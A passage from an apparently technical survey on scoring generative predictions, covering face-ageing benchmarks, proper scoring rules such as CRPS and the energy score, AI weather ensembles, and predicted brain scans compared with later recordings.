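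An accurate older face can also fail the test. Many different faces at 40 could lead to the same face at 60, so the return step may produce the wrong one. The score probably measures how much the program damages a face in two passes. HRFAE scored only 0.60 on the celebrities described below, even though it changes faces very little. HRFAE and CUSP had the two lowest round-trip scores, and in a separate test their outputs were blurrier than those of the other two programs.

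#### Why 0.80 and 0.55 are not comparable

Kar and colleagues also compared generated older faces with real ones. They used 15 photographs of five celebrities, with one of each person aged 20 to 40, one aged 40 to 60 and one aged 60 to 80.

| Program | Round trip | Similarity to a real photograph at the target age |
|---|---|---|
| FaceTT | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| FADING | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| HRFAE | 0.60 | 0.42 |
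| CUSP | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The two scores in the first row have different maximums, so the 0.25 difference between them can't be read as the loss between preserving an identity and predicting a face. The round-trip score compares a photograph with a reconstruction of that same photograph, so the pose, lighting and expression can all match, and the maximum is 1. The other score compares pictures from different occasions, so even a perfect prediction of the older face could score well below 1 if the real person was smiling or looking to one side. The round-trip average also includes every possible cycle of age ranges, while the other includes only targets above 40.

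Both scores rank the four programs in the same order, which is weak evidence that the round trip is related to accuracy. It is weak because two unrelated scores would agree on the order one time in 24, and because a program that mangles faces will do badly on both.

#### The shortage of paired photographs

Kar and colleagues justify the round trip by saying that paired photographs (pictures of the same person at both ages) are scarce. They are scarce for training, which can take many thousands of people, but testing needs far fewer. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found 856 pairs with gaps of more than 20 years in FG-NET alone, and the figure of 0.55 comes from pairs that Kar and colleagues collected themselves. Five celebrities are too few for a precise answer. Testing more people would make it more precise, whereas running more round trips would only better measure whether the program can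 reverse its own changes.

Kar and colleagues also complain that real photographs of one person vary a great deal. That is a good reason to compare each prediction with several photographs of that person.

### Photographs near the target age

Qi and colleagues do this. For each target age they collect real photographs of the person within three years of it, r₁ to r_M, and keep them out of the training data. The score of an output y is its similarity to the best match:

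ID(y) = max s(f(y), f(rⱼ)), taken over j = 1, …, M

Taking the best match reduces the penalty for differences in pose or lighting, because one of the photographs may have been taken in similar conditions.

MyTimeMachine learns from about 50 photographs of one person. In the age progression test, it learned from photographs taken between the ages of 20 and 40, then aged a new photograph taken at 40. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.62 for FADING, which had not learned from the person's own photographs. When Qi and colleagues adapted FADING to each person with Dreambooth, a standard method for teaching an image generator a particular subject, its score rose to 0.72. But its faces missed the target age by an average of 20.2 years, compared with 6.3 for MyTimeMachine, because Dreambooth had made FADING reproduce the person at roughly the ages in the training photographs. A face can therefore score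 well by resembling the right person at the wrong age, so evaluators should report the age error beside the score.

The best of many matches is usually higher than a single match, so scores based on different numbers of photographs are not comparable. For example, if similarities varied independently around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten would average about 0.58. The score also favours MyTimeMachine over its rivals, because MyTimeMachine was trained using the same formula and the same recognition model, ArcFace, on the training photographs. Holding back the test photographs prevents the program from copying them, but it could still have learned to produce details that raise ArcFace's score and mean little to people.

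Qi and colleagues partly guard against this. They showed raters real photographs from near the target age, and the raters preferred MyTimeMachine's results to those of FADING and two other programs. They also tested MyTimeMachine and FADING on five people who were not celebrities but had documented their ageing on YouTube. MyTimeMachine scored 0.74 and FADING scored 0.67, so fame is unlikely to explain all of MyTimeMachine's advantage.

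### Statistics of real ageing

*DiverAge* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs in a different way. It sorts them into eight age groups, from 0–5 to 71–100, and calculates the average similarity between two photographs of the same person for every pair of groups. It then rescales the averages so that the average within each age group is 1. The resulting table, Z, shows how quickly people stop resembling their younger selves.

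To score a program, they generate one face per age group from a single input and measure the similarity Sᵢⱼ of every two generated faces. The error is the average distance from the table:

E = (1/56) Σ |Sᵢⱼ − Zᵢⱼ|, over all i ≠ j

There are 56 terms because each of the eight groups pairs with the seven others. The error is large if a program makes someone's faces at 40 and 50 look like two different people, or if it returns eight nearly identical faces.

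DiverAge has an error of 0.056, compared with 0.086 for PADA, an earlier program by the same researchers. But DiverAge uses the same table to steer its faces while generating them, so a lower error mainly confirms that the steering works. DiverAge's error is 0.128 in a later comparison in the same paper, so small differences between programs deserve little weight.

MyTimeMachine's score tests the individual case, but DiverAge's does not, because its formula for E contains only generated faces and population averages. A program that ignored the input and returned real photographs of a stranger from infancy to old age would score about as well as possible. It might even score better than a correct prediction for someone whose face changed unusually fast.

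### Reference points

A similarity of 0.55 means little until we know what other pictures would have scored. The evaluator should compare three of them with the same real photograph of the older person: another photograph of that person at about the same age, the unaltered input, and a similar-looking stranger. The stranger serves as a foil, as in the tests on people, and the other two show how much the ageing program achieved:

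gain = (s_prediction − s_input) / (s_same − s_input)

Suppose another photograph of the person scores 0.70 and the input scores 0.50. A prediction that scores 0.55 has covered a quarter of the distance from the input to a real photograph. If the input had scored 0.60, the same prediction would score lower than the unaltered input. Kar and colleagues' table has no figure for the unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show whether FaceTT's 0.55 was an improvement.

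An age progression can score lower than the unaltered photograph it was made from. *Image conditions for machine-based face recognition of juvenile faces* reports a test on 80 manual age progressions of children from FG-NET. Three commercial recognition services compared each age progression and the original old photograph with a real photograph of the same person at the target age. The old photograph scored higher in 185 of 250 cases (74%). Students in the 2020 experiment also did better with old photographs.

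#### Scoring higher than a real photograph

Another photograph of the same person gives a useful reference score, but a generated face can score higher. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for programs that put one person's face into a picture of another, which doesn't involve ageing but uses the same kind of identity score. Each program received 24 photographs of a target, and ArcFace compared its output with 24 others. A real photograph of the target scored 0.677, a program called InSwapper scored 0.715, and the paper's own program, also called MYSTIQUE, scored 0.601. Yet raters who saw photographs of the target chose MYSTIQUE's result as the better likeness in 98% of the trials against InSwapper.

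An output can outscore a real photograph because it can be more typical. Suppose any two photographs of a person have a similarity of ρ. If we average the face vectors of n photographs, the similarity between this average and a new photograph is

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of ρ = 0.677, the expected similarity between one photograph and the average of n = 24 others is 0.81. The figure is higher because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each picture, such as a squint or a shadow. InSwapper worked from this kind of average. An image that matched the averaged vector well would score higher than almost any real photograph of the target, even if its jaw were wrong. InSwapper often did get the jaw wrong, because it mostly kept the jawline of the person in the original picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't rank scores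 above 0.677.

The 98% also needs some caution, because some of MYSTIQUE's lead in likeness may come from its pictures looking more realistic. In each trial, raters also chose the picture that looked more realistic, and across the study this matched their choice for likeness 87% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested face shape on computer-rendered characters, for which they could render the correct answer. They included the original picture, with the face unchanged, as a baseline. Its jawline was closer to the correct one than the jawlines produced by four of the eight rival programs. But rendering would not solve the shortage of test cases for ageing. To render a character at sixty, someone has to decide how that character ages, so the test would measure agreement with that decision.

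### When recognition models disagree

Liu and Wilkinson (2020), in *A guided manual method for juvenile age progression using digital images*, asked five practitioners to age the same three-year-old to 6 and to 13. Three commercial services then compared the results with real photographs. These are the scores, in per cent, for the pictures at 13:

| Practitioner | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
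| A | 28.8 | 30.3 | 43.1 |
| B | 10.6 | 21.9 | 30.6 |
| C | 25.8 | 18.5 | 31.0 |
| D | 19.7 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
| E | 20.6 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

Each company defines its own scale, so practitioner E's picture can score 20.6 on one and 56.0 on another without contradiction. The rankings are a bigger problem, because E's picture is the best of the five according to Amazon, the worst according to Face++ and in the middle according to Microsoft. An evaluator who used only one service could have praised or dismissed it, depending on the service. For the pictures at age 6, all three services put D first and C last. These results cover only one child, but they suggest that recognition models agree more over short age gaps, where they are also less needed. Liu and Wilkinson advise caution when using these systems in experiments.

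The larger test in *Image conditions for machine-based face recognition of juvenile faces* found a similar disagreement. Amazon and Face++ gave clearly higher scores to the old photographs than to the age progressions, while Microsoft showed no significant difference. In the three cases with two photographs of a child at the target age, the score also depended on which one the services used.

An evaluator should choose at least two recognition models before seeing any results, and avoid any that helped to train the programs under test. If the models rank the programs differently, the report should give both rankings, because averaging the scores would hide the disagreement. The evaluator should also record the date of scoring, because a recognition model can change. Yang and colleagues note that Face++ changes at irregular intervals, and they rescored the outputs of their earlier program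 with the latest version before comparing the two programs.

### What each score misses

| Score | A wrong output that can pass | A correct output that can lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated age | A stranger of the target age | The real face of someone who looks young for their age |
| Similarity to the input | The input, unaltered | A face that has changed a great deal |
| FID and KID | Realistic older faces given to the wrong people | Best estimates that vary less than real faces |
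| User ratings without the true photograph | A believable face with the wrong jaw | A face that changed in an unexpected way |
| Round trip | Any older face that the program can turn back | An accurate older face that it turns back wrongly |
| Similarity to photographs near the target age | The right person at the wrong age, or a face tuned to the recognition model | An accurate face in a different pose or light |
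| Agreement with ageing statistics | A stranger's face at every age | The face of someone who ages unusually fast or slowly |

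## Scoring predictions that allow several outcomes

Most scores for face-ageing software apply to one face at a time. But one childhood photograph is compatible with many adult faces, so a program may offer ten candidates, and the evaluator must score the whole set against the child's actual adult face. Weather services do this kind of scoring every day. They run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 slightly different forecasts, and later compare all of them with the actual weather.

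### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely, and her penalty is the probability she gave to the outcome that did not happen. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is only 0.30, so this score gives her a reason to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule removes that reason. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as a score on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe. If every other statement does worse, the rule is strictly proper. Two old examples, with lower scores better, are:

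- **Brier score:** (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says the event is certain, where lower is better. Under the logarithmic score, she receives an infinite penalty if she claims certainty and is wrong.

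### The continuous ranked probability score

Neither rule suits a set of guesses at a quantity such as the width of a jaw. If the candidates are 30 and 32 millimetres and the answer is 31, the logarithmic score treats the set as a total failure, because it gave no probability to exactly 31. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for near misses. For an outcome y it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

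where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and the second term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In other words, it adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?" over every possible z. For N equally likely candidates x₁ to x_N, it works out as

CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − (1/2N²) Σ Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the average distance between the candidates and the outcome. The second term, half the average distance between two candidates, rewards variety. Without it, a forecaster would do best by submitting the same middling guess N times.

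Here are three forecasts of a quantity that turned out to be 3.

| Candidates | Average distance from 3 | Half the average distance between candidates | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1, 3, 5 | (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33 | 16/18 = 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the distances between candidates are 1, 1 and 2. Counting each distance in both directions gives 8, which the formula divides by 2 × 3² = 18. The second set is twice as wide, so everything doubles. For a single guess, the CRPS is the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare a program that offers one answer with a program that offers fifty.

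Many weather researchers use a "fair" version of the formula, which divides by 2N(N − 1) instead of 2N². Both sets of three would then score 0. This looks odd because the fair version estimates how well the generator would do with unlimited draws, and the estimate is right only on average over many cases. The plain formula is better if users will see exactly three faces, while the fair one is better if the three are just a sample of what the generator can produce.

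### Maps and images

An image is a long list of numbers. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced as a generalisation of the CRPS, keeps the same formula but measures the straight-line distance between two lists. We can apply it to the storm from earlier, which will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two valleys with equal probability.

| Forecast | Expected energy score |
|---|---|
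| One sharp map with the storm in one valley | 7.07 |
| One blurred map with 5 millimetres in each valley | 7.07 |
| Two sharp maps, one for each valley | 3.54 |
| Four maps with every combination of wet and dry valleys | 4.27 |

The two sharp maps together score half as much as either single map. The set of four does worse than the pair because two of its maps are impossible, one showing both valleys wet and the other showing both dry. Scoring each valley separately would miss this difference, since both sets give each valley a 50% chance of rain and have a CRPS of 2.5 there. Similarly, a set of faces could score well pixel by pixel even if they combine the left half of one plausible jaw with the right half of another.

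The energy score clearly detects the mistake when there are two valleys, but it can be less sensitive when there are more variables. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) cites criticism that the score is not sensitive enough to errors in the relations between variables. Squaring the distances in the formula would reduce it to the squared error of the candidates' average, so the spread around that average would no longer affect the score.

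### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. An evaluator can test sets of candidates for calibration by checking how often the outcome falls outside their range. With N candidates from a calibrated generator, this should happen in 2/(N + 1) of cases, or about 18% for ten candidates. If a program offers ten jaw widths per person and the real width falls outside their range for half of the people, the candidates are too alike.

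A program can be calibrated while ignoring the individual, so its forecasts should also be sharp, meaning the candidates lie close together. Gneiting and Raftery say the goal is the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Skill expresses a score relative to a baseline:

skill = 1 − (score / baseline score)

A forecast has a skill of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it only equals the baseline, and a negative skill if it is worse than the baseline. In the jaws example, the standard deviation of growth was 0.12 centimetres for all boys and 0.085 centimetres for boys with the same input. If growth is normal with standard deviation σ, a calibrated forecast has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, and the best single-number forecast has an expected CRPS of σ√(2/π).

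| Forecast for each boy | Expected CRPS (cm) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of growth among all boys (baseline) | 0.068 | 0 |
| Range of growth among boys with the same input | 0.048 | 29% |
| Average of all boys, as a single number | 0.096 | −41% |
| Average of boys with the same input, as a single number | 0.068 | 0 |

The first two forecasts are both calibrated, and the second earns its skill by being sharper. In the last row, the forecaster knows something about the boy but hides his own uncertainty, and he does no better than one who knows nothing about the boy and admits it. (The exact tie comes from the assumption that the input explains half the variance.)

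Gneiting and Raftery also warn that evaluators should compare forecasters' skill on the same cases, because some cases are easier than others. They add that a skill score is generally not proper even when the score it is based on is, so a forecaster may gain by reporting probabilities that differ from her true beliefs. For the Brier score this gain becomes negligible over many forecasts, but a test on eight faces is too small to rely on that.

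### The best of many guesses

Developers sometimes generate many candidates, compare each with the true outcome and report only the closest. If the true outcome is 3, the sets {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {3, 100, 1000} would all get a perfect score, even though the last has a CRPS of 143.

Enough varied guesses will nearly always include a good one. Suppose a randomly chosen adult face has a 5% chance of passing as a good likeness of the person. Among fifty independently chosen faces, the chance of at least one good likeness is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A developer could report a 92% success rate without using the childhood photograph. But a mother who receives the fifty faces doesn't know which one is good, so the one she picks for the poster still has a 5% chance of being a good likeness.

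The best candidate matters for some uses. Police could run all fifty faces through a database and check each hit by other means, although every added face also brings false matches. A developer with such a use in mind should report the best candidate's result alongside the result for the best of fifty strangers of the right age and sex, and should also report the result for the program's own first choice, as CASP requires for protein predictions.

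Variety is no better as a measure, since the set {1, 3, 5} is more varied than {2, 3, 4} but scores worse. Zou and colleagues used their program DiverAge to generate ten older faces for each of 500 photographs, then measured how much the ten differed using a neural network's estimate of visual difference. DiverAge scored 0.109, against 0.030 for their earlier program. They also checked the faces' estimated ages and how well the faces kept the person's identity, but didn't compare any of them with a later photograph. The faces differ mostly in wrinkles, skin texture and pigmentation. If people's jaws are harder to predict than their wrinkles, the ten faces could look varied and still all get the jaw wrong in the same way.

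### The double penalty

Squared error penalizes a forecaster twice for predicting a sharp band of rain in the wrong place, once where it rained and her map was dry, and again where her map showed rain and none fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. In the example of the two valleys, a misplaced storm had a squared error of 200, while a map with no rain would have scored 100 and the blurred map scored 50.

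*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for a regular pattern of bands. If the pattern has amplitude A and wavelength L, and the forecast shifts it by a distance d, the mean squared error is

A²(1 − cos(2πd/L))

Predicting the average everywhere, with no bands, gives a mean squared error of A²/2. The sharp forecast therefore scores worse once it is off by more than a sixth of a wavelength, which is 33 kilometres for rain bands 200 kilometres apart. The same shift hardly matters for a weather system 8,000 kilometres across, so a program trained on squared error keeps the large systems and smooths away the small ones.

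In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculated how much smoothing minimises a forecast's squared error. If a forecast's correlation with the real weather is ρ, its squared error is smallest when it varies ρ times as much as the weather does. At a correlation of 0.5, the forecast with the smallest error therefore shows storms at half their natural strength. They then retrained GraphCast, a program that makes a single forecast, with a modified error measure under which weakening uncertain features no longer improves the score. Its maps then had realistic detail down to a scale of 160 kilometres, compared with 1,250 before, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better.

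Smoothing also damages ensembles. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), it makes the forecasts in a set more alike, so the probabilities computed from them stop matching reality.

### DeepMind's rain forecasts of 2021

In 2021 the double penalty was a practical problem for nowcasting, or forecasting rain over the next couple of hours. Neural networks placed the rain fairly well but blurred it. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) presented DGMR, a DeepMind program that turned the last 20 minutes of British radar images into sharp candidate images of the next 90 minutes.

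DGMR was trained partly against two networks that learned to distinguish its output from real radar. When it was trained with those networks alone, which reward only realism, it was about as accurate as assuming the rain would stay where it was. Adding a third term that kept the average of several candidate predictions close to the real rainfall improved its accuracy.

In a test of whether the forecasts were useful, 56 forecasters at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, ranked three methods. Each forecaster judged 20 cases of medium or heavy rain from 2019, a year outside the training data. For each case, they saw the radar image at the start, the real images 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and an unlabelled forecast from each method, in random order. They were told to base their preferences on "accuracy and value". They put DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain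 cases. The other two methods were PySTEPS, which mainly moves the existing rain along with the wind, and a neural network called axial attention.

The forecasters could see what had happened, so their ratings tested accuracy more than most user ratings of aged faces do. Ravuri and colleagues say that visual realism did not sway the forecasters, who did talk about location, extent and intensity in interviews. But the forecasters also described the axial attention forecasts as "too bland" and "unrealistic", so realism probably influenced their ratings, though we can't tell how much because a single question covered both accuracy and value.

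The three methods had similar CRPS results when Ravuri and colleagues calculated the score separately for each square kilometre. Axial attention did clearly worse only when they averaged the rain over larger areas before scoring it, because its forecasts were poor at showing which places would get rain at the same time.

The forecasters' preference also didn't mean that DGMR's probabilities were right. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, a preprint of the study, reported that DGMR's candidates varied too little compared with those of PySTEPS. Forecasters who saw only one candidate per case could not have noticed this. For the published version, the team increased the variety by doubling the standard deviation of the program's random input and randomly scaling the radar images it started from. DGMR's calibration was then at least as good as that of the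 other methods.

### Ensemble forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Generative ensembles have since become part of routine forecasting. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF (2025) began running AIFS ENS, an AI system that produces 51 forecasts at a time, alongside its physics-based ensemble. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS ENS's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. AIFS ENS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

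Researchers now usually report the CRPS together with the spread-skill ratio, a check on calibration. For M candidates it is

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / error of the average

where the spread is the candidates' standard deviation and the error is the root mean squared error of their average. A ratio below 1 means the candidates are too alike. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) notes that a ratio of 1 is necessary for good calibration but not sufficient. One reason is that a system can be overconfident about storms and overcautious about calm days, and still average 1.

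The table covers four programs. FGN comes from Google DeepMind, and *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares it with GenCast, the company's previous ensemble program. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, and *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) presents a much smaller program. Bris is a Norwegian model from *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025).

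| Program | Compared with | Test | CRPS | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | GenCast | All of 2023 | 6.5% lower on average; better on 99.9% of targets | Close to 1 |
| Astra | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 732 starting times in 2020 | 7.1% lower on average; better on 560 of 570 targets | 0.90 at day 1, rising to 1.00 at day 15 |
| Sonny-ENS | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 700 starting times in 2022 | 8.3% lower on average; better on 96% of 570 targets | 0.99 |
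| Bris | MEPS, a regional ensemble | 254 Norwegian weather stations over a year | 13% lower for temperature; 0.8% lower for wind | Too little spread |

A target here is one variable at one lead time, such as temperature near the ground five days ahead. The 570 targets are far from independent, because they all come from the same year's weather.

Bris shows why the second measure is useful. It had the better CRPS, but its candidates were too alike, so outcomes would fall outside its stated range too often. FGN has a fault that neither measure reveals. Some of its humidity maps for 15 days ahead contain a visible honeycomb pattern, caused by the mesh the network uses for its calculations. A judge of realism would immediately recognize those maps as generated, although FGN's forecasts are more accurate than GenCast's.

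The starting data can also make a program score better than it would in practice. Cheon started Sonny-ENS from ERA5, a careful reconstruction of past weather that forecasters do not have in real time, and also scored it against ERA5. When he started it from data available in real time, its CRPS at day 1 rose by 9 to 14%. After day 10 the difference was less than 1.5%.

Cheon also scored warnings of extremes, such as temperatures in the top 5% for the place and month. The baseline always gives a probability of 5%. The program's skill on these hot extremes, measured by the Brier score, was 0.70 one day ahead, 0.48 at five days and 0.24 at ten. Its forecasts from five days before England's record heat of 19 July 2022 put temperatures over England and northern France between 4.1 and 12.1 degrees above normal, with an average of 7.7. The real figure was 9.35, above the average but within the range.

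### Applying this to faces and scans

The formulas apply unchanged to anything an evaluator can measure. If a program produces ten adult faces, someone can measure the nose on each and calculate the CRPS in millimetres. The baseline would be the noses of ten strangers of the same age and sex. The volume of a structure in a brain scan can be scored the same way.

Calibration is harder to check here than in weather forecasting, where there is a new outcome every day, because each child grows up only once. Evaluators can only check it across many people. Suppose a program gives a range for each person's jaw width that should contain the real width half the time, but does so only 30% of the time. In a test on eight people, as in the experiments on artists, a calibrated program would usually succeed for two to six of them. The faulty program would also succeed for two to six people about three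 times in four.

Whole faces also lack an agreed measure of distance, whereas weather errors can be measured in units such as degrees. The obvious substitute is identity similarity, s, which must be converted into a distance. The simple choice, 1 − s, is half the squared distance between two face vectors of length 1, and with any squared distance the energy score evaluates only the average of the candidates. Using the unsquared distance, √(2 − 2s), solves this. If three candidates each have a similarity of 0.5 to the real face and 0.6 to one another, the energy score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, while three copies of one such face would score 1.

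Even then, the score measures only what the recognition model's features represent, so ten faces that are all twenty years too young might still score well. A network trained to recognise objects would have different features and could rank the same programs differently. Choi and Hong also use learned features when training Astra, scoring its predictions partly by how Astra itself represents them, but they could then check the finished program against recorded temperatures and winds. For faces, the closest equivalent is to ask people who can see the real adult photograph to judge the predictions, and to include foils.

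## Comparing predicted scans and videos with later recordings

Brain scans are easier to score than faces because software can measure how much a part of the brain has shrunk. There are also large collections of scans that follow the same people over time, which researchers can use for held-back tests. Scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), launched in 2003, form one such collection, which includes healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

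### A scan two years ahead

Farki, Moradi and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Future Anatomies*, trained five neural networks to predict a person's scan 24 months later. The only input was a coarse three-dimensional map of the person's grey matter density. The test used 140 ADNI participants whose scans were not in the training data.

One of their scores was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. They also checked whether the networks had predicted the change between scans. They subtracted the first scan from both the predicted and the real later scan, then calculated the correlation between the two difference maps.

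| Network | Squared error (×10⁻⁴) | SSIM | Correlation with the real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U²-Net | 3.27 | 0.990 | 0.241 |
| UNETR | 3.39 | 0.989 | 0.231 |
| UNet | 4.23 | 0.987 | 0.202 |
| ODE-UNet | 5.02 | 0.987 | 0.253 |
| TEUNet | 5.41 | 0.988 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that the predicted changes account for only about 6% of the variation in the real ones, even with an SSIM of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The network with the best correlation had a squared error 54% larger than U²-Net's. Farki and colleagues conclude that squared error alone may be an unreliable measure of prediction quality.

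Scanner noise partly explains the low correlations. A map of the differences between two real scans contains noise from both, which no program can predict. If noise made up half of the variance in the map, a perfect prediction of the change in tissue would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (√0.5). Comparing two scans of the same person taken on the same day would show how much noise there is, as with photographs of faces.

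### Why the whole image can score well when the change is wrong

Most of a brain looks the same a year later. According to *Progression as Latent Drift* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the change that disease causes in a typical year may be less than 1% of the total variance in a scan.

Suppose a scan has 1,000 points, and disease will darken ten of them by the same amount. Submitting the old scan unchanged as the prediction gets 990 points right. A prediction that darkens ten healthy points instead still gets 980 right, although a doctor would see damage in the wrong part of the brain. If a program can only narrow the location of the ten points down to a particular hundred, it minimizes its expected squared error by darkening all hundred by a tenth of the real amount. The result is almost a copy of the old scan, a failure Feng and colleagues call "identity collapse".

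An image score therefore means little without the score of the last scan, reused as the prediction. *Temporal Flow Matching for Learning Spatio-Temporal Trajectories in 4D Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2025) reports this no-change baseline for scans of beating hearts, strokes and brain tumours. It compares the baseline with three programs designed for ordinary video and with a new program, Temporal Flow Matching, which predicts only the difference from earlier scans. These are the SSIM scores, in per cent:

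| Scans | Last scan reused | Best of the video programs | Temporal Flow Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 93.3 | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| Strokes | 95.6 | 52.8 | 97.6 |
| Brain tumours | 89.3 | 7.9 | 89.7 |

The video programs did far worse than the baseline of leaving the scan unchanged. Temporal Flow Matching beat that baseline, but for tumours its lead of 0.4 points was smaller than the variation between its training runs, and the test included only 14 patients. Farki and colleagues' table has no row for the unaltered first scan, so it doesn't show how much the networks contributed to the SSIM of 0.99.

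### Measuring parts of the brain

Researchers can avoid most of the unchanged tissue by measuring regions that Alzheimer's disease affects. These include the hippocampus, which is important for memory and shrinks, and the ventricles, which are fluid-filled spaces that widen as the tissue around them is lost. A segmentation program labels each point of the scan with the region it belongs to, and the number of points gives the volume. *Align-cDAE* (2026), which predicts ADNI scans an average of 2.93 years ahead, scores the relative change in each region. If V₀ is the first volume, V₁ the real later volume and V̂ the predicted one, the error is

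|(V̂ − V₀)/V₀ − (V₁ − V₀)/V₀| = |V̂ − V₁|/V₀

The first volume cancels out of the numerator, so this score also needs a no-change baseline. For example, if a hippocampus shrinks from 3.0 to 2.8 millilitres and a program predicts 2.9, the program's error is 3.3%, half the 6.7% error from reusing the old scan. If the hippocampus had shrunk only to 2.98 millilitres, the same prediction would have a lower error, 2.7%, but that would be four times the baseline's 0.7%.

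A baseline that is harder to beat assumes that everyone's brain ages at the average rate. Kapoor, Macke and Baumgartner (2025) built one in *MRExtrap* using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a smaller set of numbers and can rebuild the scan from them. They calculated how these numbers change per year in the average person, added that change to each new patient's numbers for every year ahead, and rebuilt the scan. They also tried using a diffusion model to estimate each patient's own rate. The test covered predictions two to four years ahead for 178 people in ADNI. The table gives the average errors as percentages of total brain volume, along with the published results of DaniNet, an earlier program.

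| Method | Hippocampus | Ventricles | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaniNet | 0.060 | 0.257 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Average rate for everyone | 0.020 | 0.322 | 0.509 | 0.399 |
| Individual rate from a diffusion model | 0.021 | 0.261 | 0.639 | 0.376 |

The individual rates may have improved the predictions for the ventricles, but they made those for grey matter worse. In a smaller test on 24 people, using a patient's own earlier scans didn't improve the average prediction either, partly because some people's brains, especially those of people with cognitive impairment, did not keep shrinking at the same rate. A predicted scan can look highly personal because it preserves the patient's present anatomy, even though the ageing it shows is an average across people.

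### Realistic scans with the wrong change

Feng and colleagues measured realism separately. They used 3,981 pairs of scans from ADNI and the Australian study AIBL, and reserved 1,140 of them for testing. Their program, Latent Drift, predicts a compressed version of the change and discards small fluctuations as noise. The table shows results for Latent Drift and three of the seven programs they compared it with. CycleGAN is an image-translation program, and BrLP and Palette are diffusion models. FID measures realism, and lower scores are better.

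| Program | FID | SSIM of the whole scan | SSIM of the change | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 12.13 | 0.961 | 0.771 | 79.4% |
| Latent Drift | 13.92 | 0.948 | 0.820 | 88.3% |
| BrLP | 19.59 | 0.857 | 0.806 | 82.8% |
| Palette | 46.74 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 82.9% |

CycleGAN produced the most realistic scans and best matched the whole later scan, but Palette, which had the worst FID of the eight programs, predicted the change better. The gaps in the third column of scores are small, possibly because maps of changes are also mostly blank and so look alike.

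For the last column, Feng and colleagues used a classifier to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from each predicted scan and compared the result with the patient's actual diagnosis at that date. Someone who has Alzheimer's disease today will still have it next year, so the classifier might do nearly as well with today's scan. The table doesn't include that comparison, so it doesn't show whether the predicted scan is more useful than today's.

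A generative model can also be less accurate by ordinary measures. *Forecasting Brain Tracer Distribution from Pre-Contrast MRI* (2026) compares two ways of predicting how a contrast agent will spread through the brain. On 22 validation patients, a network that predicts the later image directly scored 25.4 decibels on a logarithmic version of squared error, where higher is better, and a generative model scored 21.4. The difference corresponds to roughly 2.5 times the squared error for the generative model. A model that drew perfectly at random from the possible later images given the input would have, on average, only twice the smallest possible squared error, so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

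### Tumours added and erased

Realism can do more harm when a scan contains something unusual. Researchers have used programs such as CycleGAN to turn one type of medical image into another. These programs are trained partly to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones of the target type. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warned in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that such programs can add or remove signs of disease, such as brain tumours.

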